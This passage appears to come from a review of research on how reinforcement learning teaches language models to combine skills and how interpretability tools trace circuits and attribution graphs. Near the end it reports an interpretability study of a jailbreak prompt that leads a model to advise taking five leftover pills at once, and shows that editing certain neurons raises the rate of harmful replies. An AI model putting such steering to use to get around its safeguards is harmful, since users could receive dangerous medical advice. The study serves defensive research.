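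The versions that had learned F and then seen 300 combinations fit the scheme less well. They had seen G only within combinations. When tested on G alone, they almost always failed, so their coverage was close to zero. Yet some of their complete solutions used G correctly, and reinforcement learning raised their success rates to between 17 and 40 percent. They had apparently learned G in a form that the separate test did not elicit.

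Qu accepts that the experiment does not show that coverage improves on a forecast from support alone. Coverage sometimes predicted the wrong result in these cases, since two models with perfect coverage gained nothing and three with almost none improved. One result in the table does favour coverage, which is that the same 100 worked combinations helped all three models that already knew G and none of those that did not.

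Qu's account can explain much of the earlier disagreement. The mathematics and programming problems that Yue and colleagues used would mostly fall under amplification. In the string experiment, the model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward, and what the model learned about combining functions then carried over to longer problems. The failure in *Select and Improve* would make sense if the model almost never completed a chain. But these are explanations after the fact, and Qu's own test involved only two operations.

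This makes creating an ability less distinct from amplifying one. A model that solves a task once in 21,000 attempts can technically produce the solution, but hardly anyone would say it could already do the task. For developers, it is probably more useful to ask how often a model must succeed for the next stage of training to build on those successes.

### Joining stored knowledge with the prompt

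Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* that the components themselves matter. They invented biographies and asked questions that required two skills, recalling facts from training and reading new facts in the prompt. For example, one question might be what the business partner of a company's chief editor does for a living. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is.

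They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B directly on such questions, with worked answers. It scored 90 percent when a question followed a familiar sequence of relations (such as partner, then occupation) but concerned new people. It scored 76 percent on new sequences of familiar relations, and 18 percent when a sequence included a relation that had not appeared in any training question. Another table in the paper gives 8 percent for what appears to be the same test, so the size of the final drop is uncertain.

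A version that had practised the two skills only separately scored 35, 28 and 24 percent on the same three kinds of question. It was much worse on familiar material but slightly better on the unfamiliar relations. Reinforcement learning on combined questions nearly doubled its accuracy at all three levels. The version before reinforcement learning did not catch up even with 512 attempts per question, whereas the gap closed within about 32 attempts for the model that had started with combined questions. The same reinforcement learning helped models much less if they had practised only one of the skills.

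The most useful comparison held starting accuracy roughly constant. Cheng and colleagues trained two more versions, one on a tenth of the combined questions and one on a fifth, and both reached about the same accuracy as the version with separate practice. Reinforcement learning then barely raised their scores. If starting accuracy alone determined the gains, all three versions would have improved by similar amounts, so separate practice must have contributed something that starting accuracy doesn't measure. The versions might still have differed in pass@k at a large k, in which case support could explain part of the result.

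The researchers call mastery of the separate skills a strict prerequisite for combining them. That seems too strong, at least if mastery means passing a separate test of each skill, because some of Qu's models used G only inside combinations.

### Which combinations come first

When a model learns to combine its skills, it learns some arrangements before others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied this order using Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. For example, it can reach 16 from 4, 3, 2 and 2 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The basic skills are the four arithmetic operations, and each answer shows exactly how the model combined them.

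The usual ways of generating such puzzles favour simple sums. For example, a sum of four numbers can arise in 120 ways, while A ÷ (B − C ÷ D) can arise in only one. The researchers gave each pattern roughly equal weight so that a model would not find one pattern easier because it had seen more of it.

The researchers trained models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three and four numbers. The models also improved on larger puzzles, solving about 70 percent of five-number puzzles and somewhat over 40 percent of six-number puzzles within 32 attempts. In another run, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C and everything built on it from the training puzzles. The smallest model still learned to use those patterns, and it learned the three-number version before the four-number ones. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write them but very rarely did so for puzzles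 that needed them, so it mainly had to learn when to use them.

Among four-number puzzles, the models learned balanced patterns first, in which two small calculations feed a final one. Patterns with the long calculation at the end were usually the hardest. The table gives the share of answers that were correct when the last operation was a division:

| Pattern | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
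|---|---|---|
| Two numbers on each side | 88% | 91% |
| Three numbers, then one | 77% | 83% |
| One number, then three | 61% | 80% |

Park and colleagues think the difficulty comes from having to look ahead. To make 24 from 8, 8, 3 and 3, a player can write 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3). A model writes from left to right, so it has to commit to "8 ÷" before it has written the part in parentheses, which equals one third. Supervised training on the task produced a different order of learning, which suggests that the pattern comes from reinforcement learning and not from the puzzle alone. In a preliminary study of formal mathematical proofs, a model trained with reinforcement learning also preferred balanced structures. A model can therefore learn two tasks at different times even when they use the same component skills.

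Difficulty switching between skills, which lowered scores on Skill²-Bench, also shows up in training experiments. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models short programming exercises with exact answers. For example, a model might be given the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0, and insert 5 at position 1. Counting from zero, the list becomes [1, 2, 4, 3], then [2, 4, 3], then [2, 5, 4, 3].

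One set of models was trained on single insertions and deletions, and another on sequences that mixed the two. Single-step training generally improved accuracy on single steps but gave little or no gain on sequences. As the number of switches between inserting and deleting increased, the single-step models' accuracy stayed close to that of the model without extra training. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and also made the models about as good at single steps as those trained only on single steps. The pattern held in three model families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

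The gap was widest when a model had to work out several results separately and then merge them. Every model was nearly perfect at the individual steps, but as the problems grew, accuracy soon fell to almost zero for models with only single-step practice. He, Li and colleagues attribute this to early mistakes, which make every result that depends on them wrong, and to long sequences producing intermediate lists unlike the tidy inputs of single-step practice.

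Experiments with more conventional mathematics show a similar divide. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two mathematical skills separately often brought models above 69 percent on each, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 percent for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58 to 78 percent for one with 30 billion. The comparison models also had reinforcement learning, but only on separate problems, so the gains seem to come from training on joined problems.

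### Testing a model before its next round of training

A developer who tests component skills between rounds of training can overestimate or underestimate what a model will learn to do. Two of Qu's models would have passed every component test but then failed to learn the combination. Three others would have failed the test for G but later solved up to 40 percent of problems that required it. Underestimating the model is the more serious mistake if the developer is relying on an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a skill that the harm requires.

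Testing the whole task does not fully solve the problem, as Gemma's rise from no successes to 48 percent shows. Evaluators also need to compare the number of test attempts with the number the model will make in training, which may be far larger.

The forecast also depends on what the training contains. A hundred worked examples determined whether Qwen3-1.7B learned the combination at all. If a company publishes a model's weights, other people can train it on such examples. Practice on an unrelated task may also help, as when exercises with string functions improved performance on Countdown. It therefore seems sensible for a developer to repeat tests of dangerous combinations after each stage of training, even stages that seem unrelated. Before concluding that a model cannot do something, the developer could also train a copy on a few examples of the combination and test that copy.

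Qu suggests another check, which is to give the model the first t steps of a correct solution and see how often it finishes the task:

composition gap at t = success with the first t steps supplied − success with none

A large gap may mean that the model can carry out the later steps but has trouble putting the solution together alone. It could also mean that the early steps were the hard ones. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would need to vary the kind of help, for instance by naming the next operation without performing it.

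All of this evidence comes from models much smaller than frontier models, and most of it from tasks with a few exact operations and one checkable answer. Frontier models have probably practised many combinations already, so fewer of their failures would resemble those of Qu's models, which had perfect component skills but no experience of combining them. Real tasks can also be solved in several ways, so two testers could divide the same task differently and get different coverage values. The errors may go in the same direction in larger models, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

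These experiments also rely mainly on models' outputs. They can show that a model has begun to combine two skills, but not which parts of the network combine them. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking next for the attention heads that handle stored and supplied facts to see how reinforcement learning recombines them.

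## Finding the circuits for simple tasks and testing whether they combine

If a network kept each component skill in its own circuit, a developer could find the circuits one at a time and then study how they connect. Researchers found the early circuits largely by hand, so they could cover only a few tasks. Automatic methods can now search a model for the parts that matter to a task, which makes it practical to compare the circuits for many tasks and test whether two circuits can work together.

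### How an automatic search works

The search for a circuit uses pairs of inputs. A clean input produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted input is nearly the same but has a different correct answer. One common test task is indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom handed a bag to", a model should continue with "Anna". If Anna hands over the bag instead, the correct answer is "Tom". A part of the network whose activity differs between the two inputs may carry information about who receives the bag.

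Activation patching could measure the effect of each part directly, but it needs a separate run for every part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied five language models, each with between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks, and at least 229,376 neurons. Patching each neuron separately on 1,000 examples would take more than 200 million runs per task.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It relies on the gradient, which measures how much the log-probability of the right answer would change if a part's activity changed slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every part. The estimated effect of patching a part is

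score = (activity on corrupted input − activity on clean input) × gradient

This works badly if the gradient is close to zero on the clean input, as it can be when the model is already almost certain of the answer. A small change then makes no difference, even though a large one might. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs:

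score = (activity on corrupted input − activity on clean input) × average gradient along the way

Say a part's activity is 5 on the clean input and 2 on the corrupted one, and the gradient on the clean input is zero. The simple method gives the part a score of zero. If the gradients at five points between the clean and corrupted inputs are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.3 and the score is (2 − 5) × 0.3 = −0.9. Patching the part should lower the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.9.

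Li and Subramani also used relevance patching (RelP), which multiplies the same difference in activity by a different signal. This signal passes back through the network under rules that keep its total the same from layer to layer. With either method, they took the highest-scoring tenth of the parts as the circuit for each example. The task's circuit was made up of the parts that appeared in the circuits of at least half of the 1,000 examples. The researchers also tried other cut-offs.

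Another approach is to train a mask. Each part gets a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its normal activity passes through, and training adjusts these numbers to minimise

mismatch with the full model's output + λ × sum of the mask's numbers

A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. Training gradually pushes each number towards 0 or 1, so every part ends up either in the circuit or out of it. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) checked their version on small transformers compiled from known programs, and it found exactly the neurons that the programs used.

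### How to judge a circuit

Most studies test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task. Li and Subramani argue that a circuit should also be consistent across examples of the task and specific to that task. They use the Jaccard index to measure how similar two circuits are.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Accuracy after ablating random parts, minus accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by normal accuracy | (80% − 20%) ÷ 90% = 0.67 |
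| Sufficiency | Share of normal performance that remains when only the circuit works as usual | 81% ÷ 90% = 0.90 |
| Consistency | Average share of a single example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 8 parts out of 10 = 80% |
| Specificity gap | Accuracy lost on a task after ablating its own circuit, minus the average loss after ablating other tasks' circuits | 60 − 55 = 5 points |
| Jaccard overlap | Parts in both circuits, divided by parts in either | 6 shared, 4 more in each: 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43 |

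The necessity test uses random parts as a control because a network may do worse after losing any part. Li and Subramani matched the control to the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks. However, a circuit can pass this test without being specific to the task. If it contains parts that many tasks rely on, removing it can hurt performance more than removing random parts does, even if those parts don't do the computation specific to this task.

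Results also depend on what replaces the activity of an ablated part. Setting that activity to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, so many researchers use the part's average activity instead. Mondorf and colleagues found that the two choices led to noticeably different circuits, but Li and Subramani's main conclusions held under both.

### Evidence that skills have separate parts

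Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested networks for what they call structural compositionality, which means dividing a task into simpler subroutines and performing each in a separate subnetwork. In one of their tasks, a network saw four images with two shapes in each. Three of the images had one shape inside the other and touching it, and the network had to pick out the fourth, which did not. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the results, or learn a single template that covered both.

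To find out which, the researchers trained a mask to keep only the weights needed to judge "inside". If the network had learned separate subroutines, this subnetwork should succeed when the odd image breaks the "inside" rule and fail when it breaks the "touching" rule. With the subnetwork ablated, the rest of the network should do the reverse. If the network had instead learned a single template, performance on the two kinds of question should rise and fall together.

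The tests covered two types of image network and a small language model, BERT-Small, which had to find the sentence with a subject or verb of the wrong number. The results generally favoured separate subroutines. In some cases, the researchers could ablate the subnetwork for either subroutine and leave the other largely working. Other cases were mixed. One image network that had learned to combine "touching" with the number of shapes seemed to handle "touching" in a small subnetwork, while its counting was more spread out. Three of the result patterns did not differ statistically from those in networks with random weights. This control matters because a search through millions of weights may find a subnetwork that does a simple job even if the network has learned nothing.

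Pre-training made the subnetworks in the language model more distinct, but Lepori and colleagues saw no such benefit in the image networks. They also trained the networks without dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, because dropout makes networks more robust to ablation. Separate parts may therefore be harder to find in networks trained with it. The method also has the usual limit of starting with human concepts, since researchers have to name the subroutines in advance.

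### Joining circuits

Mondorf and colleagues asked whether circuits for different skills could work together. They trained a transformer with 58 million weights on ten operations that edit strings of symbols, and found a circuit of neurons for each. The circuits for operations on a single string scored above 0.94 for how well they reproduced the full model's output, where 1 is a perfect match.

Some circuits seemed to contain others. The circuits for "echo" (repeat the last symbol), "repeat" (write the string twice) and "swap" (exchange the first and last symbols) could all also copy a string. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of it lay within the others, but it could not perform their tasks. On swap problems, the copy circuit's output matched the full model's fairly well over the whole string, with a score of 0.64, but the score fell to 0.01 at the positions where swapping and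 copying give different answers.

The researchers then formed the union of two circuits, which keeps every neuron that belongs to either, and tested it on several operations:

| Circuits joined | Operation tested | First circuit alone | Second circuit alone | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat and reverse | Echo | Fails | Fails | 78% |
| Repeat and reverse | Copy | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Swap and reverse | Reverse | 27% | 96% | 45% |

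The union of swap and reverse also reached 33 percent on "shift", which moves the first symbol to the end. Joining circuits therefore produced abilities that neither had alone, but it also weakened their original skills. The reverse circuit's accuracy fell by more than half when the swap circuit joined it.

These results are weaker evidence of composition than they first appear, because the full model was trained on all ten operations and the unions recovered abilities it already had. Echo is also not the result of applying repeat and reverse in turn. Applied to A B C in either order, they give C B A C B A, while echo gives A B C C. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the union shifts the network's activity towards a state in which it can perform another operation it was trained on. A simpler possibility is that two circuits together restore enough of the network for echo to work again. Comparing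 the union with one circuit plus enough random neurons to match the union's size would help distinguish these explanations.

*CircuitTree* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) joined 39 circuits from HuBERT, a speech model, each of which detected a single English vowel or consonant. Simple unions of vowel circuits performed poorly, partly because some circuits used 2 or 3 percent of the weights and others used 15 to 20 percent, so the denser circuit dominated. *CircuitTree* corrected this by scaling each circuit towards the geometric mean of the densities. For circuits with densities of 2 and 18 percent, the mean is 6 percent, so the method scales the sparse circuit by 3 and the dense one by a third.

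The other problem was interference, since a weight that helps one circuit can harm another. The algorithm therefore goes through the network one block of weights or connections at a time. It lets circuits share a block only if every circuit's detection score stays within 0.02 of the score it gets on its own. It merges circuits in pairs, then merges the pairs into groups of four, and so on. At each stage it records what the smaller groups already share, so a later failed merge does not undo an earlier success.

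The merged system transcribed syllables made of one consonant and one vowel with 64.8 percent accuracy, compared with 66.0 percent when the 39 circuits ran separately. Nearly all the blocks (99.5 percent) were shared by at least some circuits, and 30.3 percent were shared by all the circuits in a group. Dozens of circuits can therefore use many of the same blocks with little interference. However, an additional circuit determined whether the consonant or the vowel came first, and a fixed template put the two sounds in that order, so the network did not assemble the syllables by itself. *CircuitTree* is therefore better evidence that engineers can build new systems from a network's parts than that the network itself combines them in the same way.

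### Evidence that circuits are not specific

Li and Subramani tested five language models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours mentioned in a passage, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They looked for circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks, and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons.

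| Parts of the circuit | Search method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent and, for most tasks, necessary. But for circuits found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit reduced performance on a task almost as much as ablating the task's own. A developer who tried to disable addition this way would probably also damage the model's answers to science questions.

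In the Gemma 2 models, the lack of specificity is partly due to the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 attention heads. The top tenth of these parts is about 24, and on every task, an average of 20 to 24 of those were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 20 blocks out of 26 must share at least 14. This overlap can't fully explain the lack of specificity, because most parts of the circuits in the Llama and Qwen models were heads, and the specificity gap was still less than three points.

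Li and Subramani also split each pair of circuits into the parts they shared and the parts unique to each. For most tasks, ablating the shared parts did the most harm, and the parts unique to one circuit were not specific to its task. Addition was the exception, as ablating the parts unique to its circuit removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

Neuron circuits had the opposite problem. In Gemma 2 2B, the average task circuit contained only 2,242 of about 240,000 neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons removed all accuracy on addition and 55 to 72 percent of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks. Ablating another task's neurons still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26 to 31 percent, even though their circuits were the more specific ones. The neurons that recurred were only a small fraction of those that mattered in any one example.

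Li and Subramani repeated the Gemma experiments with features, which behaved much like neurons. Their results on indirect object identification suggest why the neurons vary. Ablating the features that recurred across examples of this task left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating the highest-scoring features for each example reduced the probability of the right name by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. This inference is tentative because the per-example ablation also removed several times as many features.

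The search method also matters. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP found circuits of heads and MLP blocks with an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23. Two random selections of a tenth of the parts would overlap by about 0.05, so the methods agreed somewhat. But EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Comparing circuits without knowing which method found them could therefore reveal more about the method than about the task.

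Both methods may be right if a network has several circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that overlap by only 4.1 percent, yet each identifies indirect objects with perfect accuracy. This result counts against the assumption in many studies that a behaviour has one circuit, or nearly one. It also means that a developer who finds and removes a circuit sufficient for a dangerous skill may leave another intact.

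Li and Subramani tested only models that are small by current standards, and a larger network might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific. True-or-false logic was also a poor test for the Gemma models, whose accuracy was not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Reuse or poor resolution

Li and Subramani offer another reading of the overlap, in which the shared parts do general work that many tasks need. MLP blocks might, for example, store knowledge or convert tokens into a form that later layers can use. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the start of the text, and the other two to the words relevant to the task. If training favours general operations, the overlap may help explain how models handle new combinations of skills.

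According to Li and Subramani, earlier work on circuit reuse by Merullo and colleagues found that a task about coloured objects used 78 percent of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's circuit for indirect objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But if circuits for addition and science questions also overlap, a high overlap between two related tasks is not enough to show that they share a method.

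*Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) faces the same difficulty. The researchers traced chains of connections in GPT-2 small for three skills: using the previous token, continuing a repeated sequence, and imitating examples in the prompt. They argue that the harder skills build on the easier ones. But removing the paths for any one skill reduced accuracy on all three to 8 percent or less. This could happen if the skills are nested, but also if the paths carry something that every task needs. Testing an unrelated skill would help decide between these explanations.

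Shared parts can also carry task-specific information. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) translated the output of attention heads into the words it makes more likely. In some heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, those words described the task. One head's output corresponded to "cities" when the model had to name a capital, and to "companies" when it had to name the maker of a product. On average, 73 percent of these task heads were the same whether the prompt gave an instruction or examples.

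To test what the heads contribute, the researchers used a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which does not indicate what the answer should be. They copied in the heads' average activity from prompts about capitals, scaled it up, and found that the model named the capital more often. Activity from prompts with instructions and from prompts with examples had similar effects. Activity from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, even though the tasks may share some heads.

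An ablation test would miss this distinction. Switching off the head that signals "cities" in one task and "companies" in another would harm both tasks, so the specificity gap could be close to zero. Yet the head's activity differs between the tasks, and later parts of the network depend on that difference. Yang and colleagues found that strengthening the task heads caused more of the heads that retrieve facts to produce the right answer. This is a small example of composition, since one part's output determines what another part does.

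The same approach partly works for tasks with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located. Yang and colleagues identified the task heads for "country" and "capital" separately and activated both, which recovered between 12 and 50 percent of the model's performance. They found the heads by checking each head's output against lists of words that describe the task, so they may have missed parts of the model that represent a task in some other way.

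In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested reuse more strictly, by choosing the parts on one task and keeping them fixed when testing another. They gave Pythia-410M, a small language model, long sequences of the letters B and C, and looked for attention heads that made its answer depend on the number of each letter. They then gave it written reports and asked which of two claims more of the reports supported. Ablating eight heads chosen only on the letter sequences lowered accuracy on the reports task by 8.2 percentage points, while ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

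This is good evidence that the same heads matter in both tasks, though they might also matter for any yes-or-no question. The heads were less reliably reusable across different orderings of the letters. When Li and colleagues copied activity between sequences with different counts, heads chosen on one ordering sometimes reproduced the effect in another quite closely. Other times, the result was further from the expected effect than if nothing had been copied.

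There are at least three explanations for why two tasks might depend on the same part, and they have different consequences for anyone who wants to disable a dangerous skill:

| Explanation | Does ablating the part harm unrelated tasks? | Do smaller pieces of it separate the two tasks? | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General machinery | Yes | No | Damages the whole model |
| A skill that the two tasks share | Little | No | Disables both tasks |
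| Different skills packed into one part | Often | Yes | Disables both, but a finer method might remove only one |

Li and Subramani's results on neurons support the third explanation for much of the overlap. An MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons, so ablating the block removes many that matter to one task along with many that matter to another. General machinery probably accounts for some of the rest, since ablating even neuron circuits did some damage to other tasks. The evidence for a shared skill is strongest when researchers choose the parts in advance and then test them on a related task, as in the Pythia experiment.

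Another test would be to change the input to a shared part. If a head performs the same operation in two tasks, its output should correspond to "companies" when it is given the input from a question about companies while the model is answering one about capitals. If the head contains two unrelated mechanisms, changing one may not affect the other.

The tests would be easier to interpret in a network whose component skills are known, such as one trained on a few artificial operations. Researchers could train it on two tasks that share an operation and a third that does not, and check whether the first two share parts that the third doesn't use. They could also include problems that need several operations in a row. None of Li and Subramani's six tasks required the model to write out several steps, so it is unclear whether their results hold for the longer tasks that matter most for safety.

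## Tracing the steps behind a single answer

The circuits in the previous section summarise many examples of a task. But in Li and Subramani's tests, most of the neurons that mattered in one example did not recur in the others, so a summary can miss much of what produced a particular answer. Researchers can instead trace how the model got from a single prompt to its answer. Their main tool is the attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced other features and the output on that prompt.

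### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from the problem that many neurons have several functions. They train a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLP blocks from the residual stream. Training penalises the transcoder for having many units active at once, so each unit tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers call these units features. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which typically only about a hundred are active at each token.

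In this version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

feature activity at layer i = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at layer i)

estimated MLP output at layer j = sum over all layers i ≤ j of (decoder weights from i to j × feature activity at layer i)

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold.

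A replacement model is a copy of the original that uses estimates of the MLP blocks' outputs instead of the blocks themselves. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, where the original was more than 80 percent confident. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore calculate the gap between the real and estimated MLP outputs and add it back as "error nodes", which makes the final output match the original exactly. But nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the replacement could still produce that output by different means than the original.

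The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original run. They do the same for the rescaling between blocks. The direct influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

influence = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it. Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" has a threshold of 2. It receives 1.5 from a feature for Texas, 1.0 from one that promotes capitals, and −0.4 from a third. The total is 2.1, so the feature becomes active, but it would stay inactive if either of the first two inputs were missing.

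Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and connections that contribute most to the output, directly or through other features. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes but loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. Hundreds of nodes remain, so the researchers group related features by hand. In a prompt that called for the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers grouped the three together because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym.

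The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by suppressing or activating a group of features in that model and checking whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In the graph for this question, Lindsey and colleagues found two routes to the answer. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both routes feed a group that promotes "Austin". Texas is the bridge entity, the unstated middle item that links two facts. They also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

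The researchers then suppressed each group in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened the group that promotes capitals but left the Texas group largely unchanged. When they suppressed the group that promotes capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The researchers give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because some of the internal changes follow automatically from the method of intervention.

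The researchers found the California features for the earlier swap, which changed the answer to Sacramento, by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and building its graph. The swap is better evidence of composition than suppression alone because the later part of the computation produced the right output for a new input. The researchers also tried features for places that are not US states, and sometimes needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. The part that looks up capitals may therefore be partly specialised for states.

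### Parallel routes and planning ahead

Some answers depend on processes that run side by side. In the 18-layer model, the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" activated one route from the name to basketball and another from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general. Suppressing either route had a large effect on the answer but a smaller effect on the other route.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the two pathways that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the other mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The pathways are separate enough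 that one can be disrupted at a time, but the graph did not predict the exact error.

A model can also prepare a result before it needs it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when writing rhyming verse. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. They then suppressed both features and activated one for "green", at one position after another. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

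### What a graph leaves out

These examples are all successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The Dallas graph shows that a model can combine two facts this way, but not how often models do so.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model moved information from one position to another. The graph shows only what information moved. In the acronym example, the model had to continue "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" had almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected where the model attended. If so, the graph omits the step that determined which word came next. Repairing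 a program depends heavily on this kind of routing, since the model has to find the few relevant lines in a long context.

Each graph also covers only one prompt. Researchers can look for connections that hold across prompts in the replacement model's weights, but many of the strongest ones join features that are never active together. The section on listing the parts of a whole network says more about graphs based on weights.

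Long tasks make all of this harder. Suppose an agent reads and writes 10,000 tokens while it repairs a program. With a hundred active features per token, it would have a million active features and about 500 billion possible pairs. A graph usually explains the choice of only one token, and Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, put the time to annotate one graph fully by hand at one to two hours. If the agent wrote 2,000 of those tokens, annotating a graph for each by hand would take at least 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

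### Automating the grouping

Two projects in 2026 handed the grouping and labelling to software. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, worked with the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of transcoder features. (This is a different Arora from the one who worked on Skill-Mix.) For each neuron, ADAG records how much every input token contributed to its activity, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities:

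combined similarity = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, their combined score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. The lower score helps keep neurons in separate groups when they respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions.

A language model then writes labels for each group. To check a label, a second model uses it to predict the group's inputs or effects, and the label's score is how well the predictions correlate with the measured values. On eight groups that people had already identified in the Dallas circuit, the automatic labels scored about the same as a human expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for effects on the output (0.81 against 0.65). The software had an advantage in this comparison because it kept the best of 20 attempts at each label.

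Arora and colleagues also switched off whole groups. Llama normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Without the group labelled "Dallas Texas", this fell to 52.7 percent, and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Without a group that promotes the first token of a capital city, the model answered "Texas". These effects fit the two-step account, although switching off a group that covers both Dallas and Texas cannot show the effect of the city and the state separately.

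The researchers then applied ADAG to a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse. In this prompt, a user in a hurry mentions five leftover pills, and the model sometimes advises taking them all at once. In the test, 28 percent of replies were harmful. Switching off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88 percent, and doubling the activity of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" raised it to 90 percent. One label was misleading. Removing a group called "medication safety deflection" reduced the rate to zero, whereas a developer who relied on the label without testing the group would presumably have expected more harmful advice.

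Patel and colleagues tried a simpler method on Gemma 2 2B. A language model describes each feature from five examples of text that activate it, then sorts the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features. They tested the method on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. It found a group for the middle step in 97 of them. It missed the relevant features in two others, and in the last question the pruned graph contained none.

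The software was given the question and the model's most likely answers, so it could have inferred the middle step from them and picked features to match it. The researchers therefore tested the groups by changing their activity in the model. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it, even on questions the model had got wrong. In those cases, the model may have retrieved the bridge entity too weakly to reach the right answer.

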